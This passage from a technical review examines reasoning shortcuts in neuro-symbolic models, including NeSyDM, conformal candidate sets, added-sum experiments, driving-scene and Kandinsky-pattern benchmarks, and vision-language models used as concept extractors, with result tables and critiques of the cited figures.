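| Autoregressive | Equal | 99.9% | 0.10 | 88.8% | 0.15 |

On XOR, the only extractors with both accurate labels and low calibration error were those that could represent dependence and were trained with the equal objective. But that objective makes the model uncertain even when the data determine the digits. It lowered the autoregressive extractor's digit accuracy on Traffic Lights by 11 percentage points.

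The joint extractor has a calibration error of only 0.01 on Traffic Lights, but its digit accuracy is about what a model would get by labeling every pair other than (1,1) as two zeros. The error is low because the extractor's confidence matches its accuracy, yet it is uncertain about digits that a shared classifier can identify. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model is uncertain only about what the data leave open.

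Faronius and Dos Martires used Traffic Lights earlier in 2025 to argue that independence is not an issue in neuro-symbolic AI. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that a puzzle without shortcuts can't settle the question, because an aware model has no uncertainty to represent. They also acknowledged that DeepProbLog can represent dependence if a programmer adds extra variables to the program, though benchmark programs usually don't include them.

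### NeSyDM

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyDM, a system that keeps the independence assumption within each step but not across steps. The system starts with all the digits hidden. A network predicts them from the images, the system reveals some of the predictions, and the network predicts the remaining digits from both the images and the revealed digits.

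Given images of a 2 and a 3 from MNIST-Half, the system might reveal the first digit as 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. If it reveals a 4, the network can read the second image as 1 with certainty. So the two readings depend on each other, even though each step treats the hidden digits as independent.

During training, the system samples a reading that fits the label, hides some of its digits and has the network restore them. The objective also rewards correct labels and spreading probability widely, either over all readings or only over those that fit the label, depending on the version. To predict a sum, the system samples several complete readings and chooses the most common sum.

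The table shows the results on MNIST-Half, averaged over ten runs. The calibration error is for digits on the training sums.

| System | Sums right | Digits right | Sums right on unseen pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 0.69 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2% | 43.3% | 6.3% | 0.37 |
| NeSyDM, all readings | 99.1% | 79.4% | 10.9% | 0.38 |
| NeSyDM, fitting readings | 99.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% | 0.05 |

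DeepProbLog's results match the algebra. Either shortcut gets only (1,1) right among the 18 unseen ordered pairs, an accuracy of 5.6%. BEARS improved calibration but not digit accuracy, so its most probable reading of a 2, 3 or 4 was still almost always wrong. Its ensemble members had presumably learned the two shortcuts more often than the intended mapping.

NeSyDM's higher digit accuracy is harder to interpret. A model that blended the three mappings evenly and chose at random between equally probable readings would get 62% of the training digits right. Both versions did better than that, and it isn't clear why, since the labels don't favour the intended mapping.

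On MNIST-EvenOdd, the version that spreads probability over the digit readings that fit the sum got 98.3% of the training sums right, but only 20.3% of the digits and almost none of the unseen sums. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.81 for DeepProbLog, so a user would have seen from its low confidence that its digit readings were unreliable.

### Sets of candidate readings

Another way to express uncertainty is to output a set of possible digits instead of a single reading. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) do this for models that are already trained, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees how often such sets contain the right answer.

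The method requires some examples with annotated digits. For each example, one calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true digit. For 90% coverage, one then chooses a threshold *q* that slightly more than 90% of these scores don't exceed. The set for a new image *x* is

$$\Gamma(x) = \{\, c : 1 - p(c \mid x) \leq q \,\}.$$

If the new image comes from the same source as the annotated ones, this set contains the true digit with at least 90% probability, however poor the model is.

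The system, COCOCO, builds sets of candidates for the digits and the label, then removes those that conflict with the rule. Suppose the set for each of two images is {2, 3} and the set for their sum is {5}. The pairs (2,2) and (3,3) have the wrong sum, so only (2,3) and (3,2) remain. Each digit now depends on the other, so a model that treats them as independent can't give both pairs some probability without also giving some to the wrong sums.

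One round of removal is enough to make the sets consistent. If the rule is correct and the digit and label sets each omit the true value at most 5% of the time, the revised sets both contain the true values at least 90% of the time. In tests on eight image and text datasets, COCOCO achieved high coverage with small sets.

The guarantee is an average over all images, so it doesn't apply to each digit separately. On MNIST-Half, sets that always contained the right value for 0 and 1 could reach 90% coverage while missing 17.5% of the other digits. If the model has learned a shortcut confidently and gives the true values of 2, 3 and 4 almost no probability, the threshold has to be very loose, and even the sets for 0 and 1 may become large. The method also needs annotated digits, even though a single annotated 2 would be enough to identify the intended mapping.

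### Adding sums one at a time

An extra sum can remove the ambiguity. If the training data include 0 + 2 = 2, a shared classifier must read images of 2 as 2, since it already reads images of 0 as 0. The original sums then require it to read images of 3 as 5 − 2 = 3 and images of 4 as 6 − 2 = 4. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested whether trained networks reach this solution.

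Their own system, MatLP, encodes logical rules as matrices. They compared it with several others, including two versions of NeurASP, which combines neural networks with answer set programming. One version uses the ordinary rule of addition, and the other lists the allowed readings for each sum. The table gives digit accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Sums added | Mappings that fit | MatLP | NeurASP, listed readings | NeurASP, addition rule | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
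|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 0+2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 0+2, 0+3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| 0+2, 0+4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 19.1 | 23.2 |
| 0+2, 0+3, 0+4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 19.1 | 27.1 |

Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the test images, so a score of 41% is consistent with a model that reads only those two digits correctly. Zeros alone make up 19.1%, so Logic Tensor Networks seem to have recognised only zeros, even with all the extra sums. A model that reads 0 correctly and 1 incorrectly gets the training sum 0 + 1 = 1 wrong, so it has failed to fit the training data rather than learned a shortcut.

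With probabilistic training, the extra sum should correct the digits in stages. Suppose the network reads a 2 as 3 and a 3 as 2 with 90% probability, and reads each correctly with 10% probability. The pair (2,3) then reinforces the mistake, just as (0,1) does for a network that swaps 0 and 1. For (0,2), if the network already recognises zeros, all the credit goes to reading the second image as 2. Once the probability of reading a 2 correctly reaches 95%, the correct reading of (2,3) gets 68% of the credit, and training starts to correct the 3 as well.

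MatLP seems to have completed only part of this process. If it learned 0, 1 and whichever digits the added sums pair with 0, but couldn't work out the others by subtraction, its accuracy after each addition would be 61%, 81%, 80% and 100%. Its actual accuracy was 68.3%, 80.1%, 81.8% and 99.5%.

Takemura and Inoue attribute the success of MatLP and NeurASP to a direct link between each network output and a logical statement. The experiment doesn't isolate that factor, because the systems may not have received the same information. The listed version of NeurASP allows only (0,1) for the sum 1, while ordinary addition also allows (1,0). If its list for the sum 2 contained only (0,2), that list directly identified which image showed a 2.

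The rules that Takemura and Inoue print for MatLP go further and allow only (2,3) for the sum 5 and only (2,4) for the sum 6. These rules would identify every digit even without extra sums. However, Takemura and Inoue describe the rules in their appendix as illustrative, and MatLP's initial score of 41.1% suggests that the actual encoding was different.

The results for two systems missing from the table above probably also contain an error. Takemura and Inoue report scores of 0.2% for DeepProbLog in all five cases, and between 0.4% and 1.0% for DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars. These numbers look like fractions printed as percentages. If so, DeepStochLog's scores would be 40%, 40%, 90%, 100% and 100%, almost the same as NeurASP's with the addition rule. That would contradict the conclusion that probabilistic systems like DeepStochLog struggle to escape their initial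 shortcuts.

### When the label is a remainder

In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue used the digits 0 to 9 and labelled each pair with the remainder of its sum after division by *k*. With *k* = 7, for example, 5 + 4 has the label 2. Digits that leave the same remainder when divided by *k*, such as 2 and 9 here, are interchangeable, so a network can give them the same value. If it gives all the digits in each group one value from that group, it reads *k* of the ten digits correctly, one per group, so its digit accuracy should be about 10*k* percent.

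| *k* | Expected digit accuracy | DeepProbLog, 25,600 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 60% | 55.8% |
| 7 | 70% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 78.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3.1% |

DeepProbLog came within five percentage points of the expected accuracy except when *k* was 2, 5 or 10, the values that divide 10. Training probably cannot start in these cases. An untrained network gives each of the ten values a probability of about 10%. If *k* divides 10, every remainder is then equally likely for the second digit, so every value of the first digit is equally compatible with the label and the update is close to zero. With *k* = 9, both 0 and 9 have the remainder 0, and this small imbalance is enough for training to begin.

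The labels for *k* = 10 leave only two mappings, the intended one and one that shifts every digit by five places. The labels for *k* = 9 leave four, because 0 and 9 can each be read as either 0 or 9. None of the systems tested got more than 18% of the digits right with *k* = 10, so a puzzle that fits fewer mappings isn't necessarily easier to learn.

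## From digits to driving scenes and pretrained models

Unlike the contents of most real images, the digits in these puzzles are easy to recognise, each has its own image, and there are only ten of them. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) criticises the standard neuro-symbolic benchmarks for their simple inputs and few concepts, and proposes a set of card-arithmetic tasks with harder images and more concepts. Having each digit in a separate image may matter even more than having simple digits. MNIST-Addition has no shortcuts if a network reads one digit at a time, but street scenes don't divide so neatly into one image per concept.

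Synthetic puzzles are usually defended for their simplicity. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) argue that such puzzles keep uncertainty about the images from obscuring the cause of a failure. This is a good defence for conclusions about rules and training data, because the number of mappings that fit the labels doesn't depend on what the images look like. But the images affect which mapping a network learns and whether a remedy works, so findings about either need testing on other images.

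### Pedestrians and red lights

BDD-OIA is a collection of 22,924 dashcam images with concept annotations. The model has to decide which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. The rules connect these actions to 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a green light, a stop sign or a pedestrian.

In the best-known shortcut, the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, since both mean "stop". A simplified version with only these two concepts has four combinations. Three are labelled "stop" and one is labelled "go". A network that looks at the whole scene is a joint extractor, so it can read each "stop" combination as any of the three. That gives 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 mappings that fit the labels, of which 26 are shortcuts.

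Marconato and colleagues illustrated the danger in 2023 with an autonomous ambulance that reuses the learned concepts but is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. Of the 27 mappings, only four give the right answer for every combination under the new rule. Fifteen would make the ambulance keep driving in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian.

They then trained DeepProbLog on the real images. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over the four actions and the 21 concepts. The last two rows are baselines that use annotated concepts. One trains the extractor on the annotations alone and then applies the rules, while the other, CBM-AUC, replaces the rules with a learned linear layer.

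| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy maximisation | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With annotated concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on annotations alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

As with digits, the model predicts the labels much better than the concepts. The confusion matrices show that, for some actions, DeepProbLog mapped every combination of concepts to the same one, the collapse also seen on MNIST-EvenOdd. Annotation raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by three, so choosing a model by its action score would again favour worse concepts.

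These scores are harder to interpret than those for digits. A reasoning shortcut fits the training labels as well as possible, but the action score on test images was only 71.4. Even the extractor trained on annotated concepts scored only 60.3 on concepts, so shortcuts can't be the only reason for DeepProbLog's 39.4. Difficult images and faulty annotations also lower the score. The annotations for many left-turn examples wrongly mark the necessary concepts as absent, and training on annotated concepts didn't prevent collapse for left turns.

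### Synthetic scenes and geometric patterns

SDD-OIA replaces the dashcam pictures with computer-generated traffic scenes but keeps the same concepts and, by default, the same rules. Bortolotti and colleagues built it for *rsbench* because BDD-OIA isn't suitable for systematic tests on unseen combinations. Their generator picks the actions first, then picks concepts that lead to them, and then renders a scene containing those concepts. This let them test the ambulance example with an emergency rule that permits crossing red lights.

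Kand-Logic, from the same suite, uses pictures of coloured shapes inspired by Wassily Kandinsky's paintings. In the simplest version of the task, the model receives two images, each with three objects. Each object is a red, blue or yellow square, triangle or circle. The label is "true" if both images contain the same number of different colours, or the same number of different shapes.

This rule has a symmetry like Sudoku's. Renaming the three colours or the three shapes never changes the label. The rule also treats colour and shape alike, so a model can use its colour symbols for shapes and vice versa. Even an extractor that reads each object separately therefore has at least 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 mappings that fit any training set. If all colours and shapes are equally common, a random choice among these 72 gets a third of the concepts right on average.

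The next table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts on both tasks. The last column gives the label score on SDD-OIA under the emergency rule. Bortolotti and colleagues gave the concept bottleneck model some annotated concepts and used TCAV to extract concepts from the plain network and the CLIP model.

| Model | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA labels, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
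| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP model | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

On Kand-Logic, three of the five concept scores are close to one third, which could result from either renamed symbols or guessing. DeepProbLog's lower score comes with a collapse score of 0.69, so it used only a few of the available combinations. The concept bottleneck model predicted the concepts best and the labels worst. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its linear layer, which is too simple to express the pattern.

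Every model's label score fell under the emergency rule, by 46 points for the plain network, 18 for DeepProbLog, 15 for the concept bottleneck model, 10 for Logic Tensor Networks and 9 for the CLIP model. The drops don't follow concept quality, since the CLIP model had the lowest concept score but the smallest drop. One reason may be that the comparison mixes two kinds of failure. A programmer can replace the rule in DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks, so their errors under the new rule come largely from misread concepts. The plain network and the CLIP model have no written rule to replace, so they could fail even if they recognised every object.

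Similar ambiguities occur when a model learns to act in an environment. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door, while avoiding lava. The agent can confuse the pickaxe with the gem and still complete the task, because it has to reach both. The same confusion can make it fail another task that requires only one of them.

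### What happens to the remedies

Processing each object separately, the most effective remedy when the addition data are complete, requires knowing which part of the image shows which object. In BDD-OIA, this would need boxes drawn around the objects, which are seldom available, or an object detector, which makes mistakes. Separate processing also wouldn't remove every shortcut, and on Kand-Logic it rules out none of the 72 mappings.

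Reconstruction also becomes impractical. A decoder can redraw a handwritten 4 from its value and a few style variables, but 21 yes-or-no answers contain almost no information about what a street looks like. To redraw a pedestrian, the model would first have to separate the person from the background, which again requires boxes or outlines.

Entropy maximisation is easy to add. It raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA by nine points without lowering the action score, but it didn't stop the collapse. The penalty is lowest when a model predicts "yes" and "no" equally often for every concept, which is a poor target for concepts such as stop signs that are absent from most scenes.

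A second task can rule out shortcuts here too, but unlike with digits, someone has to answer the new question for thousands of street scenes to produce the labels.

Annotated examples remain the most dependable remedy, and on simple images a few are enough. On Kand-Logic, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 0.25 to 0.94 with prototypes and one annotated image per class. Prototypes accounted for little of this gain, because an ordinary network trained first on the same examples and altered copies of them reached 0.91. The shapes vary so little that one example of each is nearly enough. When the researchers left one class without an example, the score with prototypes fell to 0.65, although a model could in principle identify the missing class by elimination. On playing cards, *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports a concept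 accuracy of 99.6% after annotating the objects in 1% of the training set.

The same approach helped much less with driving scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated all 21 concepts in 126 images, a total of 2,646 annotations, whereas ten had been enough for MNIST-EvenOdd. Prototypes reduced DeepProbLog's collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35, but its concept F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The baseline of 0.08 is far below the 39.4% reported in 2023, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The small gain is still unsurprising, because the theory behind prototypes depends on images of the same concept lying close together inside the network, and two scenes with a pedestrian may have little else in common.

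### Models that can already read digits

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Its developers trained it on huge numbers of captioned pictures, so it can usually recognize a handwritten 4. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that such models can replace the concept extractor. In their approach, the user asks the model what each image shows, without training it further, and an ordinary program calculates the answer.

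They compared this with Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system that learns its concept extractor from the labels. Tasks included adding five MNIST digits and evaluating handwritten formulas with three digits and two operators. The third column below gives the digit accuracy that would produce each sum accuracy if errors were independent and never cancelled.

| Model | Sums right | Implied digit accuracy | Formulas right |
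|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop, trained on the task | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 97.0% | Not tested |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion parameters | 83.0% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.5% | 96.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 79.0% | 95.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.5% | 90.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 7.5% | – | 1.5% |

The larger models read about 96% of digits correctly, which is worse than a small network trained on MNIST. The smallest model did barely better than always answering 22, which would be right 6% of the time. Errors on the formulas probably came more from the operators than the digits. InternVL2.5 read digits well but got no formulas right, although guessing two operators at random would get both right one time in 16. Its score of zero therefore suggests a systematic error, perhaps in how it wrote its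 answers.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Stein and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with model size on most tasks.

The prompted models were less affected by altered images. When the researchers added 3% random noise to the handwritten formulas, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for the trained approach and by six for the prompted approach. With noise, the trained system also scored below the prompted one on sums, although the digits were still easy to see. High concept accuracy on clean MNIST images can therefore depend on peculiarities of the dataset.

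However, a prompted model's score on a digit puzzle doesn't test symbol grounding in the same way as DeepProbLog's. The prompted model isn't trained on the puzzle's labels, so its knowledge of digits comes from earlier training and from the prompt, which in this experiment included five example images with their values. By the standard applied to SATNet, the model therefore gets digit identities from outside the puzzle. This is a good way to build a working system, but it can't show whether sums are enough to teach a network its digits.

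Training the pretrained model on the puzzle's labels would make shortcuts possible again, because the labels are still consistent with the same wrong mappings. But a model that starts close to the intended mapping has a good chance of staying there, as the success of abductive learning with a pretrained guide on MNIST-Addition suggests.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) similarly divides the task between a vision-language model, which identifies objects, and a logical circuit, which applies the rules. This combination performed as well as or better than vision-language models that did the whole task alone. The circuit makes the reasoning dependable, but if the model misidentifies an object, the circuit applies the rules to the wrong input.

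### Symbol hallucination

Stein and colleagues use the term symbol hallucination for cases where a network outputs a symbol for something that doesn't appear to be in the input, and the program then gives the right answer because of it. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is faulty and only a wrong symbol can lead to the right answer.

In 2025, Stein and colleagues looked at problems that Scallop, a trained system, got right and prompted Gemini got wrong, and checked how often Scallop had used the true symbols. The share was 0% for questions about family relationships in short texts, 14% for questions about pictures of simple objects, and 16% for identifying plants from their leaves. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues cites this work as evidence that prompted language models hallucinate symbols, but in these experiments the trained system did so.

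In one leaf example, Gemini called the edge smooth and Scallop called it finely toothed. Scallop's description led to the right species, but the picture doesn't show clearly which description is correct. Ten paid participants judged 45 such disagreements. They rejected Scallop's description of the edge 58.8% of the time and of the shape 60.0% of the time. They hardly agreed with one another about texture, so the "true" symbol may not be visible in the photograph.

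These figures show that a higher label score can come from worse symbols. They don't measure how often Scallop hallucinates overall, because the researchers selected problems on which correct-looking symbols had already failed. With complete data, however, the five-digit sums leave a shared classifier no shortcut, just as sums of two digits do, so Scallop's lead on that task probably comes from reading MNIST digits better.

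### Concept labels from pretrained models

A pretrained model can also annotate concepts for training a smaller one, which would make the most dependable remedy much cheaper. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such annotations with the correct ones on three image collections: Shapes3d (computer-generated objects), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and CUB (birds). Each cell gives precision, the share of reported concepts that were present, and then recall, the share of present concepts that were reported.

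| Annotating model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The annotations were worst for Shapes3d, which a person would find easiest to annotate. The models surely know ordinary colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs in the models' training data. The annotating models were fairly small because larger ones would have cost much more to run.

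Smaller models trained on these annotations could still predict the labels. On Shapes3d, where the label was whether the picture contained a red pill-shaped object, a model trained on CLIP's annotations had a label F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on correct annotations. Their concept scores were 0.31 and 0.99. On CelebA, the model trained on CLIP's annotations had a higher label score (0.99 against 0.95) but a lower concept score (0.41 against 0.75). The concept score is the area under the ROC curve. Guessing normally gives 0.5, so values as low as 0.31 are puzzling, and only the comparison between models is informative.

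Part of the explanation is leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the label that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, the score for "blue" could also rise slightly whenever the red object is present, and the final layer could learn to use that. Debole and colleagues measured leakage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CLIP-trained model scored 0.64 on Shapes3d. DeepProbLog leaves less room for leakage because it combines concepts with a fixed rule instead of a learned one.

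### Grounding and compositional reasoning

Correct concepts are valuable mainly because a model can reuse them, but reuse also requires reasoning. Shahid and Rothe tested whether a model that recognises symbols can combine them in new ways, an ability known as compositional generalisation. They compared two main models on 84-by-84-pixel images of logic puzzles. The first, a Logic Tensor Network, went from the image to the finished solution in a single step. The second, iLTN, refined its solution over several steps and was trained by comparing the result of each step with the correct solution. Both recognised about 95% of the digits they had seen in training.

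Shahid and Rothe then gave each model 50 puzzles of three new kinds:

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Single-step model | iLTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 8% | 62% |
| Sudoku | KenKen, which adds arithmetic conditions | 22% | 52% |
| Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles that need long chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

The single-step model's average is 11.3%, which matches the reported figure. The reported overall figure for iLTN is 51.2%, although its three results average 50%. The difference between the models is large with either iLTN figure. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary for compositional reasoning but doesn't produce it.

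In the first test, neither model could name the new digits. Shahid and Rothe explain that iLTN still represented them as separate groups, which is enough to check that no digit repeats. This is again the renaming symmetry of Sudoku, so the 62% must refer to grids that satisfy the constraints, not grids with the correct digits.

The experiment also doesn't isolate grounding well enough to support its conclusion. Shahid and Rothe call the single-step model "grounding-only", but it trains on complete puzzle solutions, so it has to learn some reasoning too. iLTN adds repeated steps and feedback along the way. The results are good evidence that these additions help, but weaker evidence about what grounding alone can do.

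A third model received the digits as symbols instead of images and trained only on the reasoning. It solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average than iLTN, even though it couldn't misread the digits, and scored 0.45 for satisfying the constraints, compared with iLTN's 0.76. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain readings makes the reasoning more robust, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

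Their conclusion applies to models that have to learn to reason. In DeepProbLog, a programmer supplies the reasoning, so correct grounding is nearly all that a new task requires, as long as someone can write the rule.
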